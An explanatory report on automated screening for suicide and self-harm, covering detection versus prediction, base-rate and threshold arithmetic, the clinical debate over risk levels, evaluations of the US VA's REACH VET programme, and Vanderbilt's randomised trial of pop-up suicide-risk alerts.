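# When automated alerts about emotional distress and self-harm should lead to professional referral

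## How screening for self-harm works, and what its errors cost

Automated screening for self-harm uses software to find signs that a person may be suicidal or may be hurting themselves. Hospitals run such software over health records, schools over pupils' accounts, social media companies over posts, and chatbot makers over conversations. When the software finds a pattern it looks for, it flags the person, the message or the conversation. The flag may go unseen, but some systems also send an alert to a clinician, a reviewer, a parent, a trusted contact or the police. A referral is any step that then directs or connects the person to professional help. It can range from a helpline number on a screen to an arranged psychiatric assessment.

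Screening can reach people who would otherwise never see a clinician. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. But suicide attempts are rare in most populations, so even an accurate screen produces mostly mistaken flags. How much those mistakes matter depends on what happens to the people who are flagged.

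### Detecting and predicting

Screening involves both detecting what a person is expressing now and predicting what they will do over the next day, month or year. People often confuse these two tasks.

A reviewer can check a detection immediately by reading the message in context or asking the person who wrote it, but can check a prediction only by waiting to see what happens. A flag on a song lyric or a history essay is a false detection. If a student sincerely writes about wanting to die but never attempts suicide, the flag is a correct detection, though it would count as a wrong prediction.

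Words are the main signal for detection. They include explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and implicit signs, such as remarks about being a burden or feeling cut off from other people, which Saltz and Leibowicz note are harder to catch. Patterns over time provide information that a single message can't, since a person can move toward crisis and back to stability within one conversation. For prediction, models calculate a score from hundreds or thousands of items in health records, mostly diagnoses, prescriptions, treatments and earlier self-harm. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor, but most chatbots have no access to it. Questionnaires are used for both detection and prediction, because answers describe a person's present state and researchers can later count outcomes among the people who gave them.

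A detector might find a range of thoughts and behaviours. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Passive suicidal ideation is a wish to be dead. Active ideation is thinking about ending one's life, and the stages beyond it are intent, planning, preparation and an attempt. Self-injury is a distinct behaviour, though it is associated with a higher risk of suicidality later. A system that uses the same flag for the whole range therefore omits much of what a responder needs to know.

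Clinicians grade suicidal thoughts and behavior with the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which researchers first designed for clinical trials. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists its five levels of ideation: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. Other parts of the scale record how frequent and controllable the thoughts are, and what the person has already done. A short version has six questions. Under the scoring in *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, thinking about a method counts as moderate risk. Intent, a worked-out plan, or any preparation or attempt in the past three months counts as high risk. Some evidence supports this ordering. Among adolescents in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the risk of a later attempt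 was four times as high with ideation that had included intent at its worst as with current ideation.

The other yardstick is item 9 of the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. It asks how often, over the past two weeks, the person has had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way", with four possible answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Because the item combines a passive death wish with self-injury, a positive answer does not show which one the person means. Some studies, including *A Bayesian network analysis of psychosocial risk and protective factors*, nonetheless treat any answer above "not at all" as suicidal ideation.

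Item 9 is good evidence of how someone feels, but it predicts suicide attempts and deaths poorly. Gregory Simon and colleagues followed outpatients in Seattle who had answered it. Psychiatric News (2013) reported that over one year, 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide and 0.3% died by suicide, compared with 0.4% and 0.03% of those who answered "not at all". Treating "nearly every day" as a forecast of an attempt within the year would therefore be wrong 96 times in 100. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) point out in *Suicide risk assessment* that even with a tenfold increase in risk, 99.7% of people with near-daily suicidal thoughts remain alive.

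Screening also misses people. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had given no positive answer to the self-harm item. Some probably concealed their thoughts, as Teismann and colleagues estimate that 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them. Others may have had nothing to disclose yet, since 11 to 17% of people who have attempted suicide report having had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

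### The steps of response

The least intrusive response to a flag is for a chatbot or human listener to reply supportively to what the person has written. The next least intrusive is to give a helpline number, which in the United States and Canada is 988, by call or text. The person can ignore either one, and no third party learns anything. But Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a system that breaks off the conversation and displays a number may in effect abandon someone in a crisis.

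In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next helper. Research cited in the primer found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A clinician's assessment takes more time for both clinician and patient, may include questions the patient doesn't welcome, and usually adds an entry to a medical record. The two can also draw up a safety plan together, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts.

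Telling a relative permanently takes away the person's control over who knows. Emergency dispatch, the most drastic response, sends police or an ambulance crew to the person's door for a welfare check or to take them to hospital, and some of these visits end in involuntary admission.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Three numbers describe a screen's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are true cases. This is the number that matters to whoever has to act on a flag, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is among everyone screened.

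In a group of 100,000 people, of whom 500 will attempt suicide within a year, a screen with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 400 of the 500 and miss 100. It would also wrongly flag 4,975 people, or 5% of the 99,500 who will not make an attempt. The table shows the same calculation for suicide deaths, at a rate of 15 per 100,000 and with the same sensitivity and specificity.

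| Per 100,000 people screened | Attempt within a year | Death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 15 |
| Rightly flagged (true positives) | 400 | 12 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 100 | 3 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 4,975 | 4,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The screen is equally accurate in both columns, and only the base rate differs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flag is right equal the odds before screening multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity). This multiplier, called the positive likelihood ratio, is 16 here. Half of the flags for attempts would be right only if the ratio were 199, which requires a specificity of 99.6% at the same sensitivity.

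The example overstates how accurate the software is. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Choosing whom to screen can matter more than improving the model. Spittal and colleagues calculated that with a ratio of 10, the share of flags that would be right is 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeat self-harm in that same group.

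Designers can also change the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. Raising it reduces false positives but misses more cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Targets that sound good can still allow many false positives. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, describe a review that judged suicide-prediction studies against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. In the example above, a screen that just met those targets would wrongly flag 49,750 people to find the same 400.

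Shortening the time window increases the number of false positives for each correct prediction, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients just discharged from psychiatric hospital, one of the highest-risk groups in medicine, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correct prediction of suicide, there were about 77 false positives over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a single day. These are calculated figures, and the daily one is rough. But the decision to send an ambulance concerns the next few hours, so a predictive score is least useful for the most drastic response. Detecting what the person has just said about intent and plans, and having somebody ask them, provide better grounds for sending one.

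### What each kind of error costs

A false negative leaves a person in crisis without help. It does more damage if other people take the missing flag as a sign that the person is safe. They may well do so, since Teismann and colleagues observe that clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients labelled low-risk.

A false positive can lead to unwanted help or the loss of help the person wanted. Clinicians may postpone a high-risk patient's trauma treatment, restrict the patient's movements or keep them out of parts of the mental health system. Police visits can also be dangerous. People tell one another about these experiences. Some people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and many users hide suicidal thoughts for the same reason. This makes the screen less sensitive, so heavy-handed responses to false positives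 can cause false negatives in other cases.

False positives also use up clinical time. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimate that a 15-minute evaluation of a flagged patient costs $76. Evaluating all 5,375 people flagged for attempts in the example would take about 1,340 hours and cost about $408,500, or roughly $1,020 for each true case. Clinicians who see a dozen false flags for every true one may also develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to the flags.

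### A rule for acting

These costs fit into a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *b* the benefit of acting on a true case, and *c* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on the flag yields *b* with probability *p* and costs *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Doing nothing yields zero by comparison. Acting is therefore better when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

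*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If the benefit of responding to a true positive is 99 times the harm of responding to a false one, a response is justified when the flag has a 1% chance of being right. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the chance must be at least 10%, and if the two are equal, 50%. In the worked example, 7.4% of the flags for attempts are right, which means 12.4 false positives for each true one, so a response is justified if its benefit is more than about 12.4 times its harm. For the flags for deaths, the benefit must be about 417 times the harm.

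Under the rule, a low positive predictive value is not disqualifying in itself. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes the same point with a measure called net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how much each matters relative to a true positive. It adds that the calculation may show that an intervention isn't worthwhile for any patient.

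That can happen because *b* depends on how often the referral works. It equals *e* × *v*, where *v* is the value of preventing the harm and *e* is the share of true cases in which the referral prevents it. Suppose *v* is 200 times *c*. If the referral works in half of true cases, the threshold is about 1%, and flags that are right 7.4% of the time are well above it. If it works in one in twenty, the threshold is 9.1% and the same flags are below it. If it never works, *b* is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no flag justifies acting.

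Ross and colleagues added costs to a model of this kind. They compared follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a patient and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, with cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. They considered a programme worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of life in full health. To meet that limit with phone calls, at least 0.8% of flagged patients had to be people who would attempt suicide. The threshold for therapy was higher, at 1.7%, because therapy is about three times as effective but costs about eleven times as much. When the researchers halved the effect of each intervention, the thresholds doubled to 1.6% and 3.4%.

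Thresholds of 1 or 2% are normal in preventive medicine, though they can seem strange to anyone who expects a prediction to be right more often than not. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) once their yearly risk of stroke passes a threshold between 0.6% and 2%.

Applying these figures to automated alerts requires caution for two reasons. First, the evidence that the interventions work came mostly from people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and people flagged by software may respond differently. Second, the model includes only money and time as costs, leaving out stigma and lost trust. That omission is acceptable if an alert leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a police visit.

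Each response has its own *b* and *c*, so each needs its own threshold. For a supportive reply, *c* is close to zero, so a weak flag is enough. For telling a parent, *c* may be large, and it varies between families. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* makes a similar distinction, concluding that low predictive value rules out relying on a model for involuntary holds, but that low-risk interventions may still benefit from it. A single threshold for every response, from giving a helpline number to requesting a welfare check, will be too high for the helpline number, too low for the welfare check, or both.

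Systems can move up the steps by gathering more evidence at each one. Suppose the 500 people in the example are instead writing today about real suicidal intent, so the task is detection. Suppose also that a human reviewer reads all 5,375 flagged cases, passing on nine in ten of the true ones and rejecting nine in ten of the false ones. That leaves 360 true positives and about 498 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 7.4% to 42%. However, the review also adds a delay and leads to another 40 people being missed.

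In practice, health systems choose their cut-offs by weighing accuracy against the staff they have and how well the intervention works, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*. The cut-off should be set so that even the lowest-risk person flagged has a *p* of at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). Applying the rule to the average person flagged would set the cut-off too low, because people just above it have a lower probability than the flagged group as a whole.

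### The dispute over risk levels

Clinicians disagree about whether to sort people into low, medium and high risk. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells them not to use risk scales or risk levels to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment, in recommendations reproduced in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*. NHS England has since issued guidance that also rejects the practice. Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, welcomed that guidance but objected that it still requires a "risk formulation" from clinicians. By contrast, *A Southeast Asian expert consensus on the management of major depressive disorder* recommends structured assessment and stratification for patients with suicidal behaviour, though its panel doubted that severity alone was a sufficient basis.

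The critics' main evidence is a 2016 review by Large and colleagues, *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of patients rated high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest, and close to half of the suicides were among patients not rated high-risk. Large and colleagues also argued that sorting patients by risk, however accurately, is pointless unless there is some intervention that high-risk patients should get and low-risk patients should not.

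Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that much of this criticism is an objection to risk categories, and that a good tool should give a probability. Clinicians could then set the threshold to suit the decision and the patient, perhaps requiring a higher score before admitting someone with strong support at home. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that predictive value will always be low for suicide, but argue that this may not be a problem where the intervention is harmless, and say that blanket rejection of the tools comes across as "ideological". Fazel helped build one such tool, OxSATS, which estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. The pair also concede that they knew of no study measuring how clinicians' use of any suicide prediction model affects patients, which is a large gap in the case for using one.

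Spittal and colleagues object to the economic argument because, although follow-up calls may be cost-effective at a sensitivity of 17%, 83% of the people who go on to make an attempt never get a call. They would offer every patient treated for self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare. Their objection is strongest where a low score leads someone to withhold help, since the 83% are no worse off if the alternative was to call nobody.

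On Large's figures, sorting patients by risk changes what a clinician should do only if the response becomes worthwhile at a risk between 0.9% and 5.5%. If the threshold is lower, every patient should get the response, and if it is higher, a high-risk label is not enough to justify it. The threshold is plausibly below this range for safety planning with psychiatric patients and far above it for involuntary admission. That leaves disagreement over help that works but is scarce, such as a course of therapy, where the defenders of sorting have the stronger argument.

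Teismann and colleagues would replace prediction with three questions: what is driving the crisis and what the person needs, how severe the suicidal thoughts are now, and whether the person can make their own decisions. They argue that coercion would be justified only if the person lacked that capacity. They compare severe suicidal thoughts to chest pain, which doctors treat according to how it presents, without first calculating who will die. They admit that grading by severity has the same statistical problem as prediction, since most severely suicidal patients will not die by suicide in the near term. On this view, the C-SSRS is still useful for describing what someone is thinking, even if one doubts the "high risk" label printed beside the score.

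Their remedy requires a patient in the room and, for the narrative part of the interview, about ten minutes to talk. A company that screens millions of conversations needs a threshold to choose whom to approach, but it can base that threshold on what people have said about their present state and leave more serious steps to someone who has spoken with them.

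## The US Veterans Affairs list of highest-risk patients

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, has used a programme called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) since 2017. Every month, a statistical model scores patients' health records, and each facility receives a list of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. The list is based entirely on prediction, so a patient can be on it without having said anything about suicide. Clinicians review the listed patients' care and contact them, usually with a phone call and an offer of help.

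### From health record to phone call

Scientists at VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on the model in 2013. Their first version used 381 variables. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021) that, in an early test, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall. Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, then helped cut the variables to 61. He told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that adding variables improves predictions up to a point and then makes them worse.

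The variables include earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, certain prescriptions, recent emergency visits, and demographic details. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* describes this as the probability of suicide over the next 12 months, but *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes it as the probability over the next 30 days. The difference matters little for the list, because VA sets its threshold by patients' rank rather than by a particular probability.

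A facility with 20,000 patients gets 20 names, whatever their scores. Two patients with the same score at different facilities may therefore get different treatment, but each facility knows roughly how much work to expect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited seven facilities by video for its report *Veteran Suicide* (2022). Their lists for June 2021 ranged from 16 to 46 names. The national total is about 6,700 names a month.

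Each facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who has a week to choose a clinician for each new patient on the list and notify that clinician. Patients already in mental health care are assigned their own mental health clinician, and the others usually their primary care clinician. The clinician then has another week to check the patient's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and contact the patient. The clinician may offer a safety plan, closer follow-up or more treatment. These conversations have no script and the help is voluntary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that callers tell patients about their elevated risk, offer them resources and ask what would help. If a patient is on the list again the next month,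 the clinician decides whether to call again.

REACH VET is too slow for emergencies because it runs monthly and the follow-up can take two weeks. VA has other ways to find emergencies. Its clinicians ask patients the C-SSRS questions at least once a year and can put a "high risk for suicide" warning on a patient's record.

### What staff did with the lists

In March 2017, the first month that McCarthy and colleagues examined, clinicians tried to contact 43% of the patients on the lists. By December 2018 they were trying to contact 86%, and they reached 71% of those, or 61% of everyone listed. VA officials told GAO that clinicians were trying to contact 99% by June 2022, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients they reached.

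Part of the improvement may have come from coaching. In an evaluation described in *Learning health systems*, sites that were not fully carrying out the programme got individual advice on fitting it into routine care. Some coordinators still told reporters that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

GAO also examined whether the lists gave staff new information. Between February 2017 and June 2021 the model listed 98,814 veterans, and 76% of them had no high-risk warning on their record beforehand. This suggests the model was finding people whom clinicians had overlooked, although officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the people on their lists, who were in treatment there. A clinician may know a patient well without having marked them as a suicide risk. After the listing, clinicians added the warning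 for about 7% of the veterans who had lacked one.

Of 351,234 entries on the monthly lists, 72% were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. A patient's score changes slowly because the model uses two years of records. VA's internal evaluations suggested that the lists consisted largely of patients already getting its most intensive mental health care, for whom another call may add little. VA officials proposed focusing outreach on high-risk patients who were disengaging from treatment. One facility official told GAO that the list helps most with patients such as those newly diagnosed with cancer who come in often for medical treatment but have no contact with mental health staff.

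### Effects on attempts and deaths

Patients tend to join the list when their records look worst, for example after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay. Many would improve over the following months even without the programme, a pattern called regression to the mean. In a simple comparison of patients before and after listing, that improvement would look like an effect of the programme.

McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this using a design called triple differences. They measured how patients changed between the six months before they joined the list and the six months after. They then subtracted the change among patients in the next 0.2% by risk, who fell just below the threshold and were not in the programme. Finally, they applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before REACH VET existed, and subtracted the difference in change between the same two risk groups. The analysis covered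 173,313 people, including 40,816 on REACH VET lists.

The table shows the calculation for suicide attempts.

| Change in share of patients with a documented attempt (percentage points) | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Difference between periods | | | −2 |

Most of the 10-point fall would probably have happened without the programme, since the share fell by 7 points among the patients whom the model would have listed in the earlier period. The estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points, or 5 points after McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The adjustment more than doubled the estimate, which is odd because the four groups were similar in age and sex, so the effect could well be nearer to 2 points than to 5. The groups' attempt rates also had slightly different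 trends before anyone joined the list, although the researchers considered the difference close to zero.

Other features of the study could hide part of the benefit. Clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may record attempts they would otherwise have missed. The analysis also included everyone on the lists, even those nobody managed to contact, so the effect on those who did talk to a clinician may have been larger.

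Over six months, patients on the lists each completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments than expected from the comparison. They also missed fewer appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among patients who had not had a safety plan in the previous two years, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% of the equivalent group before the programme. Five in six of the listed patients without a recent plan therefore still had none after six months, even though safety planning is one of the main things clinicians are supposed to offer.

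The evaluation did not find fewer suicides. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 patients on the lists died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier period (0.25%). The difference could easily be due to chance. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction in suicides, but had about 146,000.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. They reported hazard ratios, which compare death rates; a value below 1 means fewer deaths than expected. The ratio for suicide was 1.25 at 12 months (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). The 24-month interval includes anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly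 a quarter. Detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, so a study of one year's lists would be too small.

VA's technology chief, Charles Worthington, told Congress in 2025 that the programme reduces suicide attempts, and the evidence supports him. Neither evaluation found that REACH VET saves lives, although David Shulkin, who launched it as head of VA's health system, told Government Executive that research had shown it was doing so. VA's own researchers, some of whom had helped build the model, did most of the work on both evaluations.

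### What the list misses

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* tested the original model and found that only 0.05% of the patients the model flagged died by suicide, and that it missed 98.1% of the patients who did. McCarthy's evaluation found a higher rate, 0.28%, but that was over six months, or about 0.05% a month, so a shorter follow-up would explain the gap. The model did better, though still poorly, at predicting attempts and deaths together. Among veterans involved with the criminal courts or prisons, who have a much higher suicide rate, it missed 82.4% of deaths.

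The list misses most suicides mainly because it is so short. A group with 0.1% of the patients and 1.9% of the suicides has 19 times the average risk, which is a strong result for a model of this kind. But even if the calls prevented every suicide among the people on the list, suicides among VA patients would fall by only about 2%. The model also scores only people who have had VA care in the past two years, and roughly three in five of the veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VA health care that year or the year before.

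Ross and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 26% for the VA model at a specificity of 95%, which means listing about 5% of patients. At current numbers, this longer list would have about 335,000 names a month instead of 6,700. Clinicians would have to contact 50 times as many people to include roughly 13 times as many of those who die.

Other record-based models have the same problem. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of such models. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. At a suicide rate of 0.7% a year, 6% of their flags would be right. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the sensitivity was 46%, and 17% of flags would be right. The sensitivity for self-harm was higher, at 82%, in studies that compared patients who had harmed themselves with a selected group who had not, but this design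 tends to exaggerate accuracy. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

They concluded that the models were too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. The models fully met one of 12 standard criteria for a screening programme and partly met another. Their objection that such models miss most of the people who will die is weaker for REACH VET, because VA also screens its other patients, so a low score should not deprive anyone of care they would have had without the model.

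Kessler told Government Executive that VA would find three times as many of the people who die, for the same money and effort, if it applied a different model only to veterans who had recently been in hospital. One study in Spittal's review gives this some support. A newer model tested on the records of veterans in psychiatric hospitals was correct for 1.6% of the patients it flagged over 180 days, nearly six times the share on the REACH VET lists. The higher base rate among hospital patients would explain the difference. But a list limited to hospital patients would leave out people like the cancer patients whom the official described to GAO.

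### Whether a mostly wrong list is worth having

Whether 0.28% is too low depends on what VA does with the list. The table gives the full thresholds from Ross and colleagues, who accepted costs of up to $150,000 per year of healthy life.

| Response to a flag | Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | Share of flags that must be right: attempts | Share of flags that must be right: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
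| Safety plan and follow-up calls | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 36% | 1.7% | 0.15% |

If VA contacted the 5% of patients at highest risk, its model would have a sensitivity of 26%, which is accurate enough for calls but not for therapy. The threshold for calls is very uncertain, ranging from 7% to 37%. The much shorter REACH VET list meets the thresholds more easily, with a suicide rate of 0.28% in six months, four times the threshold for calls and nearly twice the threshold for therapy. The thresholds should apply to veterans too, because they hardly changed when Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the suicide rate in their model.

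For each patient on the list who dies by suicide within six months, about 360 do not. At the prices Ross and colleagues used, $76 for an evaluation and $96 for follow-up calls, evaluating and calling all 361 would cost about $62,000. If the calls prevented 17% of suicides, the cost would be about $365,000 for each death prevented. That is within the limit if the person then has at least two and a half years of healthy life.

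This argument supports using a list even if almost nobody on it would have died by suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel's modelling study of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness, supports the same argument. It found that giving extra help to patients with a predicted risk above 1% would save money in England and slightly improve health. The people on VA's lists often have other problems too. In McCarthy's evaluation, 158 of them died within six months from accidents and other external causes, nearly twice as many as died by suicide. A review of their care could be useful even if they were never at risk of suicide.

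The argument is weakest in its assumption that calls prevent deaths. Ross and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall by the same 17% as attempts, but Dent and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. People who die by suicide tend to be older and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt, and are more often male, so a programme may help one group more than the other. Dent and colleagues' 12-month result also appears to rule out a 17% fall in suicides, though their 24-month result does not. The fall in attempts is still a benefit and probably justifies a phone call, but it would be a poor basis for anything more intrusive.

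### Women and the 2025 revision

Because the list has a fixed length, any weight that moves one group onto it moves others off. In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that reports on women, published an investigation of the model's original weights, which also appeared in The Markup as *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024). It found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that affect only or mainly women. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" raised a patient's score, and no similar combination existed for women.

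The model also left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, which means sexual assault or harassment during service. One in three women veterans tell their VA clinician that they have experienced such trauma, compared with one in 50 men. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* notes that patients who report it have higher suicide rates. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports that Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, had already complained that the model used men as its baseline. Miller replied that VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables when it built the model. His interview also appears in HackerNoon's reprint of the investigation, *This Suicide Prevention Algorithm for Military Veterans*.

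Women made up 7% of the patients on the lists in McCarthy's evaluation. That share does not prove bias on its own, because a model that predicts deaths correctly will list fewer women if fewer women die. A better test is whether the women who died were as likely to have been on the list as the men who died. The omission of sexual trauma is a reason to suspect that they were not, since including it would have helped the model distinguish women at higher risk from those at lower risk. The criticism came after the suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

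VA launched REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Its developers used 650 variables instead of 61, and the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. They combined several prediction methods, which can reduce the problem with extra variables that Kessler described. Some of the variables describe the area where a patient lives, which may provide some of the same information as race.

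The developers report that the new model finds more of the true cases, concentrates risk more strongly at the top of the ranking, and performs equitably across demographic groups. If that holds in use, it answers the main criticism of the original. In a November 2025 funding law, Congress encouraged VA to keep using predictive models. But better predictions will prevent more suicides only if the calls work. Both evaluations of the programme's results cover patients whom the original model listed, the last of them in June 2021, so the effect of version 2.0 on attempts and deaths is still unknown.

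## Pop-up alerts to doctors in the Vanderbilt trial

REACH VET sends names to a coordinator once a month. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tried a faster system, in which a model scores patients as they check in for an appointment and the clinician about to see them receives a notice. They also tested it in a randomised trial, which VA had not done with REACH VET. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* that clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits when a pop-up interrupted them, and at 4% when the notice appeared only in the chart. The trial was far too small to show whether these assessments prevented suicide attempts.

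### The model and its threshold

The model, VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood), estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within 30 days. It uses age, sex, race, diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits over the past five years and deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. Because it needs no questionnaire, it can score anyone with a medical record. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its developers trained it on 3,250 cases of attempted suicide and 12,695 adults with no history of an attempt.

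The team first ran the model for 296 days on inpatient, emergency and day-surgery visits without showing clinicians any alerts. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) sorted the predictions into eight bands by score in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*. In settings where staff did not already screen everyone, the top band started at a score of 2%, which became the trial's threshold. Adding up the bands shows how lower thresholds would have performed.

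| Threshold | Share of visits flagged | Attempts found, out of 58 | Flags followed by an attempt within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 29 (50%) | 1 in 225 |
| 1% | 20% | 46 (79%) | 1 in 283 |
| 0.6% | 30% | 54 (93%) | 1 in 363 |

Halving the threshold would have doubled the number of flags and found 17 more attempts. The scores also overstated the risk, since an attempt followed only 0.45% of visits with scores of 2% or more. The 2% is therefore better read as a ranking than as a patient's real chance of an attempt.

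### What the clinicians did

The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in three neurology divisions, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive conditions. Some neurology patients, including those with Huntington's disease, have a higher risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients.

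The software randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alert designs. In the first, a window opened on the clinician's screen. In the second, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the chart's summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window. Either way, the clinician could choose to assess the patient with the C-SSRS or by another method. Vanderbilt's ethics board waived patient consent because asking for it could have prompted the conversation the trial was measuring.

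| | Pop-up | Passive notice | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The odds of a decision to assess were 17.7 times higher with the pop-up (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The rate was about 11 times higher, not 18 times higher as Walsh and colleagues describe it.

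The 42% counts clinicians who told the software they would assess the patient, but only about half of them recorded doing so. The documented rate of 22% is safer to compare with the previous year's rate, and is nearly three times as high. But that comparison was not randomised, and clinicians who got the passive notice oddly documented fewer assessments than clinicians had a year earlier with no notice. The trial's count may include only assessments that followed a click in the alert window, while the earlier count included any assessment in the notes. If so, the pop-up's real effect was larger than the comparison suggests.

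Clinicians did not choose to assess the patient after 168 of the 289 pop-ups (58%). The published results do not separate the pop-ups they dismissed from those they left unanswered. Few clinicians explained why. They entered 40 comments across both groups, calling the alert inappropriate for the patient in four and saying the screening had been postponed in two. Most of the other comments recorded whether the clinician had screened the patient and whether the result was negative.

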